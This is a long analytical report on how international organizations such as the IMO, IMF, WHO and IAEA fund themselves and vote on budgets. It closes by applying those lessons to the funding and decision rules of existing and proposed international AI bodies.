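The IMO sets safety and pollution rules for international shipping. Since its first year, it has based each member's dues partly on the size of that member's merchant fleet. Under its *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1959), each member paid a flat sum of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on its share of the UN budget, plus an amount for every 1,000 tons of shipping on its register.

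IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991) replaced the flat sums with percentages. Members first divide 2.94% of the total equally, then divide 12.5% of the remainder according to bands based on their UN shares. The rest, about 85% of the total, depends on gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed space. Each member pays one share for every 1,000 tons above the first 50,000. The wording of the second step is ambiguous, and on another reading tonnage would determine 87.5% of the total.

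For example, Liberia, the world's largest shipping register, paid £5.5 million in IMO dues for 2025, according to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*, out of a total of about £37.6 million.

| Part of the dues | All members (£ millions) | Liberia (£ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal minimum payment | 1.1 | 0.006 |
| Bands based on UN shares | 4.6 | Less than 0.004 |
| Tonnage | 31.9 | About 5.5 |
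| Total | 37.6 | 5.5 |

*Calculated from the 1991 formula, for 176 members.*

Liberia's fleet grew by 3.2% in a year to almost 300 million gross tons in November 2025, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Liberia strengthens top flag position while Singapore leapfrogs Hong Kong*. If its 2025 IMO dues were based on the fleet of a year earlier, about 290 million tons, Liberia paid roughly £19 per 1,000 tons. It would have owed less than £4,000 in total under the UN scale's limit for the least developed countries.

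### Who pays for ships under foreign flags

Liberia's bill is so large because most of the ships on its register belong to foreigners. Many shipowners register under a flag of convenience, or open flag, in a country that accepts foreign-owned ships and often charges low taxes. More than 55% of the world fleet now sails under such flags, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. European owners control about 36% of the fleet, but only 16% flies a European flag.

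Marina Civil's *UNCTAD*, citing the UN's trade and development body, reports that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had a combined 46.5% share of world carrying capacity in January 2025. If their share of gross tonnage is similar, these three states pay close to 40% of all IMO dues. European states pay about £5 million of the tonnage part of the dues, for the 16% of ships under their flags. They would pay more than £11 million if dues were based on control of ships rather than flag.

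The registers probably recover the money from shipowners. At £19 per 1,000 tons, a ship of 100,000 gross tons costs its flag state about £1,900 a year in dues, a small amount to add to a registration fee. The formula therefore works somewhat like a tax on shipping that flag states collect. It reaches ships wherever their owners live, more directly than a formula based on national income could.

It also makes the IMO less dependent on the largest economies. The bands based on UN shares bring in only £4.6 million in total, so a rich country with few registered ships owes little, and the IMO can absorb a late payment from it. The IMO collected 99.1% of its dues for 2025 and more than 95% in each of the past ten years, according to its *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements*.

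The IMO's stricter penalties may have helped. A member can lose its vote if it has not paid within a year of the due date, compared with two years at the IAEA. Since 1991 a state has also had to pay its debts, or commit to a payment schedule, before it can stand for election to the IMO's Council. But the largest payers run shipping registers as a business and have a strong interest in staying in good standing with the IMO, which regulates ships. The same penalties might do much less to persuade the American or Chinese finance ministry to pay.

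### Do the IMO's dues grow with shipping?

The IMO's Council proposes how much members should pay in total, as *Council, 135th session (C 135), 19 to 21 November, 2025* (IMO, 2025) records for the latest budget, and the Assembly of all members approves the amount. The tonnage formula then determines how members split that sum, so a larger world fleet does not automatically raise the IMO's total income. If every country's fleet doubled and the Assembly kept the total at £37.6 million, the price per 1,000 tons would fall from about £19 to £9.50.

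If WIPO's patent applications doubled at current fees, its patent income would roughly double. The IMO fixes its total income instead of its price, so growth in shipping lowers the price per unit without bringing in more money. A formula can therefore follow an industry very closely, as the IMO's does, and still not let the organization's income grow.

The IMO's dues have risen unevenly in recent years. They rose by 5.6% in 2025, to £37.6 million, according to the yearly totals in Cyprus Shipping News' *IMO Assembly adopts strategic plan, budget, resolutions* (2023). The Assembly then approved £38.1 million for 2026 and about £38.8 million for 2027, according to the IMO, rises of 1.3% and 1.8%. Liberia's register grew faster than either rate in the year to November 2025. A few years cannot establish a long-term trend, but dues that tracked the fleet automatically would not depend on what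 the Assembly had decided two years earlier.

In 2025 members revised how they divide the costs. The change was meant to calculate each state's tonnage more precisely, according to IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025). Such a change can correct an unfair bill, but any cut in one state's dues is added to what other states pay.

The IMO also has a source of income that is more like WIPO's. In 2025 it earned £18.0 million from commercial activities, mainly selling publications and running a cafeteria, up 14% from 2024. The increase of about £2.2 million was slightly larger than the rise in members' dues that year. These activities cost about £8.3 million to run, and much of the surplus goes to helping poorer countries apply shipping rules. Donors gave another £18.3 million, so dues supplied about half of the IMO's total revenue of £78.0 million.

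### The IMF's five-year reviews

The IMF lends to countries short of foreign currency. Each member pays a capital subscription, called a quota, which also determines its votes and how much it can borrow. Quotas fund loans, unlike dues, which pay for staff and programmes. But the IMF also needs to grow, because a crisis in a larger world economy requires larger loans.

The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires a general review of quotas at least every five years. Changing quotas requires 85% of the total votes, and each member must consent to its own increase. The United States has roughly 16% of the votes, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*, so no increase can pass without US support.

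The reviews have not led to regular increases in quotas. In 2010, at the end of the fourteenth review, members agreed to double quotas. They linked the increase to an amendment of the Articles that changed how members choose the Executive Board, and the amendment also needed the support of members with 85% of the votes. The reform took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it in December 2015. The fifteenth review ended without an increase.

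A duty to review quotas forces members to discuss them, but members can fulfil that duty and still leave quotas unchanged. Suppose the Articles instead raised quotas by 3% a year unless members with 85% of the votes objected. Total quotas of 476.4 billion SDR, the IMF's unit of account, would then rise to about 552 billion after five years. To stop this, the United States would need allies with another 69% of the votes, whereas under the present rule it can block an increase by not voting for it. Governments would still have to find the money, and national parliaments could refuse it.

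### The increase agreed in December 2023

The sixteenth review shows how an increase can stall even after members have voted for it. *IMF greenlights 50% quota boost for global financial stability* (Kipruto, 2023) reports that members approved a 50% rise on 15 December 2023 with 92.9% of the votes. The United States must have voted in favor, because the other members together have only about 84% of the votes. But the increase could take effect only after members with 85% of total quotas had formally consented, and the United States cannot consent without approval from Congress.

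The IMF's *Status of Consents* and its later updates, both titled *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*, show how the process slowed.

| Date | Members that had consented | Their share of quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 42 | 36.65% |
| 30 April 2025 | 109 | 70.22% |
| 29 October 2025 | 132 | 72.78% |
| Required | – | 85% |

Another 23 members consented between April and October 2025, but their small quotas added less than three percentage points to the total. Even if every remaining member except the United States had consented, the total would still have been below 85%. The Executive Board has repeatedly extended the deadline, most recently to 15 November 2026 (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*).

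The increase had still not taken effect in mid-October 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that his government was working to secure congressional approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. In the same statement, he said the IMF "has sufficient resources to accomplish its mission", which gives Congress little reason to hurry.

Congress might find this increase fairly easy to accept, because every quota would rise by the same percentage and the United States would keep its share of the votes and its veto. The US commitment to the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of credit lines through which members lend to the IMF, would fall correspondingly, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to approve the change.

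The increase would also add less lending capacity than its size suggests. In April 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, spoke of the "fire power" it would give the Fund. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes this as an extra $1 trillion in lending capacity. But when members approved the increase, the IMF said it would maintain its existing lending capacity by using more quota money and less borrowed money, so the $1 trillion is probably its total capacity. Replacing borrowed money is still worthwhile, because quotas are permanent while creditors can decline to renew a loan. WHO prefers dues to gifts for the same reason.

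The veto may give the United States influence over more than the size of quotas. GZERO Media reports that the IMF has cut back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the Trump administration. Bessent has since said that the two sides are "very aligned". The administration may value the delay as a reminder of its power. But its public support for the increase and its request to Congress make that less likely, and the slowness of Congress is enough to explain the delay, as it was after 2010.

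Members have yet to settle the harder question of how to redistribute quotas. The sixteenth review left it open because the increase is proportional to members' current quotas, Context.ph reports. A change in shares would reduce some members' relative influence even if all quotas grew. In April 2026 the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed principles for future talks, including the seventeenth review. The chair's statement from that meeting (IMF, 2026) says that reforms should be "gradual" and "widely acceptable", and describes reviews as "opportunities to review adequacy of Fund resources". Bessent wants any redistribution to follow a new formula, which members would first have to negotiate.

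## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Members can hold back growth in all nine of the organizations described so far, but they do it in different ways.

| Organization | Basic rule on budgets | When real growth stopped | Who could block a rise | What filled the gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Statute: two-thirds of the Board and of the Conference | Mid-1980s, with a few exceptions | 12 of 35 governors; in practice, a few delegations | Voluntary contributions | Real cuts and late payment in the 2020s |
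| WHO | Constitution: the Assembly approves the total, by two-thirds under its own rules | 1982–1983 | Just over a third of those voting | Earmarked gifts | Dues up 20% in 2023 and again in 2025; US exit in 2026 |
| UN | Charter: two-thirds of the Assembly | Early 1980s | Just over a third of those voting; since 1986, often fewer | Earmarked money, mostly for other UN bodies | Slow growth, then cash crises |
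| Biological Weapons Convention unit | No organization in the treaty; parties decide by consensus | Three staff from 2006, a fourth agreed in 2022 | Any party | – | New duties without matching staff |
| OSCE | No founding treaty; states decide by consensus | 2021 at the latest | Any of 57 states | Small cash surpluses | A 10.9% cut for 2026 |
| OPCW | Convention: consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds | No real growth from 2019 to 2026 | Just over a third of those voting | Voluntary contributions | Unpaid dues and a pause in operations |
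| WIPO | Fees supply most income; members approve spending | Income has kept growing | Members, but only for spending | No gap in income | Surpluses |
| IMO | The Assembly sets the total; tonnage sets most shares | No clear stop | The Assembly | Sales and gifts | Dues supply about half of revenue |
| IMF | Articles: 85% of votes, plus members' consent | No quota increase in force since 2016 | The United States alone | Borrowed money | Increase of 2023 still not in force in October 2026 |

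### Did the founders set the limits?

The budgets of the IAEA, WHO and the UN grew under the original voting rules, and their growth slowed in the 1980s under the same rules. The rules alone cannot explain that change, so these three cases do not fit the claim that founding choices limit later growth.

WHO provides the best evidence because its members changed course a second time. Under the same constitution, they let dues grow, froze them for decades and then raised them twice. The other two cases add less evidence than they seem to because the Geneva Group pressed for the same policy in all three organizations, which makes them closer to a single case than to three independent ones.

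The cases support the founding claim better where a decision needs unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement. A single party could keep the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit at three people. A few governments left the OSCE without a new budget for more than four years. IMF members voted for larger quotas, but the increase cannot take effect without American consent. In these bodies, the decision rule is enough to prevent growth that most members want. But only the IMF's rule comes from a founding treaty that deals with the organization's money. The OSCE has no such treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention created no organization that would need a budget.

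The founders of the IAEA, WHO and the UN made it easy for later governments to stop growth, though they did not decide when it would stop. Every increase needed a new vote, and nothing tied the total to prices, the world economy or the amount of work. Contributors who wanted a freeze only had to withhold support for an increase. It may be unfair to blame the founders for everything they failed to prevent, and there is little evidence that a different text would have worked. WIPO is the only organization in the table whose income rises without a vote, and its members still limit its spending.

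### Four obstacles to growth

The effect of a veto is visible because most members support an increase and it still does not happen. Examples include the IMF's quotas and the WHO talks of January 2022, when a few governments held out against higher dues. Those governments had no formal veto, but they could block the increase because the other members kept seeking consensus.

A formula that fixes only each member's share of dues can hold dues down without anyone objecting. *International organizations and differentiated universality* describes the UN scale of assessments as a "surprisingly stable formula" for dues in the UN secretariat, the specialized agencies and other UN bodies. Members used such scales both while budgets grew and while they stood still, so the scales do not explain the change from one to the other. But they make it hard for a willing government to pay more in dues. A state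 with a 10% share that wants to pay another 1 million in dues must persuade the other members to pay another 9 million. If they refuse, it can give the extra million only as a voluntary contribution.

Linking programmes can stop them from growing even when every member wants one of them to grow. Suppose donors would pay up to 13 million for inspections that cost 10 million, but recipients will agree only if aid rises by 6 million. The package costs 16 million, so the donors refuse it, although they would have paid for the inspections alone. The IAEA's safeguards and aid are linked in this way, but more loosely. At the OSCE, disputes over election monitoring and Nagorno-Karabakh held up money for everything else.

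Earmarked money may also weaken the case for higher dues, because a government that can pay directly for the programmes it values loses less from a frozen budget. This effect is the hardest of the four to prove. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) report in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* that core funding for development organizations stayed largely stable after 1990 while earmarked funding grew on top of it. Earmarked money could have added to core funding without holding it back, or core funding could have grown if donors had had no alternative. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and Heinzel and colleagues leave the question open.

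High income from donors has not protected income from dues. The UN's total income reached a record $74 billion in 2022, yet by early 2024 its secretariat, which depends on dues, was running short of cash, as The Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024) notes.

If gifts had been relieving the pressure to raise dues, dues should rise when gifts fall. The recent fall in aid is a rough test of this. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the quick* (2026) reports that contributions to the UN's development and humanitarian work fell to $45.2 billion in 2024, 17% below their 2022 peak, with a further 12% fall projected for 2025. WHO's members did raise dues in May 2025, partly because they feared for the organization's survival, but the UN General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 and the IAEA's members froze theirs. The test is imperfect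 because many governments were short of money for both dues and gifts, but it gives little reason to expect dues to recover on their own when donors leave.

### Why donors earmark, and what it costs

Donors' reasons for earmarking affect whether they would agree to pay higher dues. In *Financing the United Nations*, Bayram and Graham (2017) ran two experiments and studied how the United States funded the UN from 1945 to the 1980s. They found that a state is more likely to accept compulsory dues when it agrees with the governing coalition (the states whose views prevail) about what the organization should do and what is affordable, and more likely to choose voluntary funding when it disagrees about either. Disagreement about policy was particularly important in explaining the recent growth of earmarking.

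This fits the large earmarked gifts to WHO from governments that had supported the freeze on its dues. If they earmark because they disagree about policy, greater efficiency alone may not persuade them to move money back into dues, since cutting a secretariat's costs does not make its members agree on priorities.

Heinzel and colleagues measured how earmarking affects projects by comparing earmarked projects with core-funded ones. Their data covered 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects. They counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was earmarked, and their comparison allowed for differences between countries, sectors and years of approval.

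The World Bank's evaluators rate the Bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6. Earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower on average, which is just over 1% of the distance between the worst and best ratings. The difference in supervision costs was much larger. In a smaller set of about 3,100 World Bank projects, earmarked ones cost around 1.5 times as much to supervise each year as comparable core-funded ones, probably because they require extra work on fundraising, reporting and donor relations. Supervision is only part of a project's cost, so the whole project does not become 50% more expensive.

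Donors might have chosen weaker projects to begin with, for political reasons. To address this, Heinzel and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a project has earmarked money but should not affect its quality in any other way. They used the share of earmarked projects among loans of the same type in the same year, and controlled for how well other projects of that type performed. The results for ratings and costs both held. But their checks show that the ratings result could disappear if 15% of the apparent effect came through another channel, and the cost result if only 6% did. They consider this acceptable, but the margin is thin for the cost result, which is the more important of the two.

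The evidence is also weaker outside the World Bank. Earmarked projects had lower ratings at all three regional banks, but the difference was statistically significant only at the African Development Bank. The sample included only 14 projects from the Caribbean Development Bank. The data did not reliably show that earmarked projects were less likely to achieve their objectives. Earmarking therefore seems to make an organization's work more expensive, with at most a small loss of quality.

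IFAD was the exception, with slightly better ratings for earmarked projects, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that this is because IFAD raises its core money flexibly, without the usual norms about how donors share the burden. A donor that wants to give more can add to the core budget, which a fixed scale of dues would prevent. This explanation comes from an interview with an IFAD official, and the study did not test it.

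The sample included no inspectorate or health agency, so the figure of 1.5 does not apply directly to the IAEA or WHO. The same mechanism probably operates at both, since their staff also spend time raising and accounting for donors' money. But a development bank designs and supervises separate projects, while much of the work of WHO and the IAEA consists of permanent services that donors cannot easily divide up.

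As recently as 2023, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya wrote in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* that nobody had systematically studied how funding structures affect performance. In *Core funding and the performance of international organizations*, a study of UN Development Programme projects, Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria note that freedom from donors can help staff adapt to local conditions but can also let them neglect what members want.

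In *Siloes of influence*, Reinsberg and Heinzel (2026) introduce a set of new studies and conclude that governments use earmarked funding and bilateral staffing programmes to build separate areas of control within organizations. They write that this often raises costs and undermines an organization's authority as an expert body. Reinsberg is an author of all four works, so the conclusions would be more secure if other researchers reached them independently.

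### How early advantages last

An arrangement can also become hard to change because the people who benefit from it gain the power to protect it. Political scientists call this path dependence. *The path-dependent design of international organizations* (Hanrieder, 2015) uses the idea to explain why WHO's six regional offices are nearly independent of headquarters, even though many governments and several directors-general have tried to bring them under control.

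The states of the Americas had run their own health bureau since 1902, and they made up 20 of the 51 delegations at the 1946 conference that wrote WHO's constitution. They prevented the conference from dissolving the bureau into WHO, and the constitution said only that integration should follow "in due course". Ratification then took almost two years, during which the bureau raised money and advised its members to delay ratifying until WHO offered acceptable terms. WHO's negotiators reluctantly accepted an agreement that preserved the bureau's independence.

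WHO's constitution gave headquarters more control over the five other regions. The Executive Board was supposed to appoint their directors in agreement with regional committees of member states. In practice the committees followed the American example and chose the directors themselves, and the Board confirmed their choices. The directors also prepared regional budgets, so countries that wanted help from WHO had a reason to support the directors. Between 1956 and 1964, New Zealand, Australia and Ireland each proposed stronger central control over appointments, without success.

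In the 1970s Halfdan Mahler strengthened the regions further. He needed their help to promote basic health care in poor countries, so he gave the regional directors control over their budgets and most of their staff. They accepted the powers but did little to carry out the policy. In 1987 the American and Guyanese members of the Executive Board proposed returning authority to headquarters, but the Board could not agree. Gro Harlem Brundtland tried again from 1998 with a single budget for the whole organization, but some regions, including Africa, kept budgeting almost as before.

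Within a few years, practice departed from the text of WHO's constitution. A bloc of loyal members and an organization that existed before WHO had more influence than the constitution's clauses on regional directors. A drafter who looks only at a charter's wording could easily miss such pressures.

Hanrieder does not study dues, but her argument partly applies to them. The freeze also had beneficiaries, whose interests probably helped it outlast the budget problems that first justified it. But the freeze was easier to undo, because the Assembly votes on a new budget every two years and nobody held a post that depended on keeping dues flat. Regional directors have their own electorates and can refuse to carry out a reform. Members agreed to end the freeze after about forty years, while the regional offices had kept and even extended their powers after more than sixty.

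### Do the large contributors decide everything?

The voting rules may matter less than they seem to if the largest contributors shape both the rules and the budgets. They could insist on a veto where they expect to need one and accept majority voting where they can get their way by threatening not to pay. The rules would then reflect the contributors' power and would explain little by themselves.

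There is good evidence that large states have influence beyond their votes. *Limits of Expertise* (2026) summarizes research showing that American allies receive some IMF and World Bank loans with fewer and looser conditions. It also cites studies finding that the World Trade Organization's dispute body sometimes avoided ruling against the United States, which has no weighted vote there. At the UN, the United States and China have two of 193 votes but pay 42% of the regular budget, according to *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis*, an article from the human rights organization ISHR.

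Funding methods may follow from politics in the same way. *Resourcing international organisations* argues that new forms of funding have contributed to the fragmentation of international organizations but may not have started it. This agrees with Bayram and Graham's finding that donors choose voluntary funding when they disagree with the majority.

The freezes at the IAEA, WHO and the UN do not show whether power or rules limited growth, because the same contributors wanted the same policy in organizations with similar voting rules. The contrast between the two weapons conventions does not help much either. The United States rejected the protocol that would have given the biological convention inspections, so power may explain why that convention has only a small support unit. The IMF's delayed increase is also hard to interpret, because the United States both holds the veto and is the largest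 contributor. Its wishes are hard to define as well, since the administration supports the increase but needs Congress to approve it.

Other comparisons count against the explanation based on power. Russia could block the naming of attackers in Syria at the Security Council but not at the OPCW a few months later, although its power had hardly changed. In the 1970s the large contributors regularly lost budget votes at the UN, and the budget grew by about 5% a year in real terms. If their opposition had been enough to stop this growth, it should have stopped earlier. Greater determination among these states in the 1980s could account for the timing, but only if determination is measured independently of the outcome, since otherwise the explanation can fit any outcome.

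The United States also failed to weaken WHO's regional offices in 1987, when it was the largest contributor. Hanrieder acknowledges that this evidence is limited because no major group of states had threatened to leave WHO unless it reformed. At the OSCE, the United States did threaten to leave, and it got the budget cut it wanted. Rules and established interests may therefore withstand ordinary pressure from a powerful member but not a credible threat to withdraw.

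Secretariats sometimes act against their donors' wishes. In *Local orders in international organisations* (2013), Hanrieder describes how WHO began to shrink its well-known AIDS programme in 1990 although donors and member states still supported it. *The Political Economy of International Organizations*, a review of the research, concludes that a focus on states misses the influence of officials and interest groups. But one programme is a small part of a budget, and the power to close it does not let officials make governments pay for a larger organization.

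The most direct test would be a case in which large contributors opposed higher dues, were outvoted and paid anyway. WHO's 2025 increase comes close, because China first resisted it and later let it pass. China may have done so because it expected to lose a vote, or because the US withdrawal gave it a chance to gain influence at WHO.

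## How existing and proposed AI bodies are funded and take decisions

Four international bodies for AI already exist in some form. The UN has a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, which depend on its shrinking budget. China is setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) under a new treaty. National AI safety and security institutes cooperate through a network. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies, hosts an AI partnership.

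| Body | Who pays | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | The UN's existing budget, and donors | The General Assembly sets their terms, by vote if necessary |
| WAICO | China's account of the signing does not say | A Council decides; the same account gives no voting rule |
| Network of institutes | Each government pays for its own institute | Governments choose what to take part in |
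| OECD partnership | Members, on terms that the OECD's Council sets | OECD decisions normally need the agreement of all its members |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies with one resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish one main report a year. Governments, companies and other groups discuss that report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. Neither body deals with military AI.

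The UN General Assembly gave the AI bodies it established in 2025 no budget of their own. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute, but it specifies no sum or number of staff. Both provisions appear in almost the same words in a draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June, so they were not last-minute concessions.

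An instruction to fund new work from existing resources is stricter than zero nominal growth, because the new work starts with no budget of its own. Those resources are also shrinking, because the General Assembly has cut the UN's regular budget.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has a central role in supporting both bodies. It has secured "only a handful of posts" and relies heavily on voluntary contributions, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count*. In December 2024, the committee that advises the Assembly on budgets recommended funding the UN's new digital work in phases and clarifying some of the office's functions. Such caution is normal with a new office, but each later phase now has to compete for funding with posts that the UN is cutting elsewhere.

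So far the lack of money has not stopped the Panel from working. The office and two UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The experts took up their posts in February 2026, and by July they had produced a preliminary report on the opportunities and risks of AI. A panel that reviews published research once a year can manage with a small staff. Testing AI systems or investigating accidents would cost far more. The Assembly would have to provide that money and also a new mandate, because the current one covers only "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

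Both limits date from the Panel's founding, but they are much easier to change than a treaty. The Assembly can widen the mandate with another resolution and fund the work by a two-thirds vote on the budget. According to the UN General Assembly's record, it adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but it has since been willing to vote on AI. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Assembly overwhelmingly approved the Panel's members despite strong American objections. The American delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

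The United States could not prevent the appointments, but it has more influence over the Panel's funding. If the Assembly gave the Panel $10 million a year from the regular budget, the American share would be $2.2 million. The United States could pay that share late, as it has done with the rest of its dues. Supporters may therefore prefer voluntary contributions.

Companies can also contribute, so AI developers could help pay for the body that assesses the effects of their products. Candidates for the Panel must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly wants all voluntary contributions made public, but the resolution does not limit any donor's share. The Global Solutions Initiative wants clear and consistent criteria for vetting outside money.

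The Assembly did not specify how the 40 experts should settle disagreements over their report. At the Dialogue, two co-chairs write a summary, so governments do not have to agree on a text. In 2027, however, the co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. If the co-chairs seek consensus, a few governments could weaken or block the agreement.

The Assembly may also decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews them at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution contains no expiry date, so the bodies probably continue if the Assembly does nothing. However, opponents could use the review to ask for changes before the first panel's experts finish their terms in early 2029.

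### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in 2025 (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Togo, Vietnam and others followed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

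Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, its foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify, that there were 38 founding members and that preparations to set up the organization were continuing, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

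The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. SESEC reports that the Council can also admit observers. Outside observers have found much less information about funding. The agreement was not yet public when the Hungarian site Ludovika examined the new organization. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, wrote that little was known about how it would operate or who would fund it. Russia's foreign ministry has since published the agreement, according to Klerk.ru. China's official account of the signing gives no budget, staff number or voting rule.

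Whatever formula WAICO uses, its membership makes it likely to depend heavily on China for funding. China's share of the UN scale is 20.0%, while that of Brazil, one of the larger founding economies, is about 1.4%. If the shares of the 37 members other than China add up to 5 percentage points and WAICO divides its dues in the same proportions, China would pay 80% of them.

| Share of WAICO's dues | China | The other 37 members |
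|---|---|---|
| No cap | 80% | 20% |
| With the UN's 22% cap | 22% | 78% |

Under the cap, the other members would have to pay almost four times the share that matches their capacity to pay. They would be unlikely to agree to that for a large budget, so either the organization stays small or China pays for most of it. If China paid 80% and paid late, a reserve of the size the IAEA has proposed would soon run out.

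Dividing the votes would also be hard. With one vote per country, China would pay four-fifths of the dues but have one vote in 38. If votes were proportional to dues, China could pass any decision that needed less than 80% of the vote, and the other members would have little reason to attend. Consensus would protect both China and the other members from being outvoted, but any one of the 38 governments could hold up a budget.

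China has already promised to pay for some AI cooperation itself, outside any WAICO budget. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China finances most of the practical work this way, WAICO's Council could control little money even if there is plenty of activity around the organization. Poorer members might readily accept this, since they would receive the training without paying higher dues.

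### The network of institutes and the OECD partnership

Governments formed the network of national AI safety and security institutes in 2024 without a treaty or compulsory dues. Each government funds its own institute and decides which joint tests or research projects to join, so no member can veto another's spending or withhold dues from a common budget. A government that wants to do more can enlarge its own institute, which it could not do under a shared scale of assessments.

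The disadvantage is that nobody can direct the network as a whole. It cannot assign work to an institute against the wishes of that institute's government, and it has no staff to send to a country without an institute. Its capacity can grow quickly in a few rich countries and still be missing where it is needed. A new government can also shrink its country's institute without consulting the other members.

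SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart, oriented towards developing countries, to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. That partnership began in 2020 and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. Article 6 of the OECD's founding convention of 1960 requires decisions "by mutual agreement of all the Members", unless members unanimously agree on another rule for special cases. A member that abstains does not block a decision or have to follow it. Under Article 20, the OECD's Council sets the scale for dividing general expenses among members and decides how to pay for anything else.

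The UN Panel's limits come from an ordinary resolution, but the OECD partnership operates inside an organization whose founding text gives each member a veto. A single member could therefore normally stop the OECD from adopting a larger AI programme. In practice the veto may cause less trouble than it did at the OSCE, because OECD members agree on more and the partnership does no inspections that a member might want to obstruct.

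### What the proposals leave open

Most proposals for new AI bodies start with what the body should do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible institutions, from a commission that builds scientific consensus to a joint project on AI safety, but does not set a scale of dues or a voting threshold for any of them. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the proposals it reviews into seven models, also by function. Starting with function made sense in 2023, when governments had not yet agreed that they needed any new institution. But two bodies with the same functions can develop very differently if only one has to win a vote for every budget increase.

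*Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) draws lessons for AI from the IAEA, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and other security agreements. It compares the agreements' purposes, powers, governance structures and cases of non-compliance. Voting rules fall under governance structure, but finance is not one of the four headings. A designer who followed this framework could give an inspectorate strong powers and a workable board but still leave it dependent on a few contributors that pay late.

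The omission matters most for proposals that involve inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 under which an international body would track advanced chips and restrict large training runs. The work would grow with the number of chips and data centres. If members let the budget rise only with inflation, it could fall behind the workload faster than the IAEA's did, unless remote monitoring became much cheaper.

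### Intelsat and other weighted systems

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has looked more closely at ownership and votes. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) proposes Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites, as a model for a joint project to build AI as capable as humans across most tasks. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a better comparison than a weapons programme or a physics laboratory because most uses of such AI would be commercial.

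Intelsat began in 1964, and its permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Each country named a telecommunications body to invest in the system, and that body's share of the investment was based on its share of the use. Votes on the Board of Governors were weighted by investment, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. The other governors split any excess equally.

Suppose three members need 100 million for satellites. Demand later doubles, mostly because of member C, and they need 200 million.

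| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Investment (millions) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Votes | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Use after demand doubles | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Investment (millions) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Votes | 35% | 25% | 40% |

C pays for most of the expansion because it uses most of the new capacity, and it gains votes as it pays. If contributions were based on national income, A and B would have to finance more of C's growth and would have good reason to resist it. Intelsat's members also earned a return from user charges, so investment was not purely a cost to a finance ministry.

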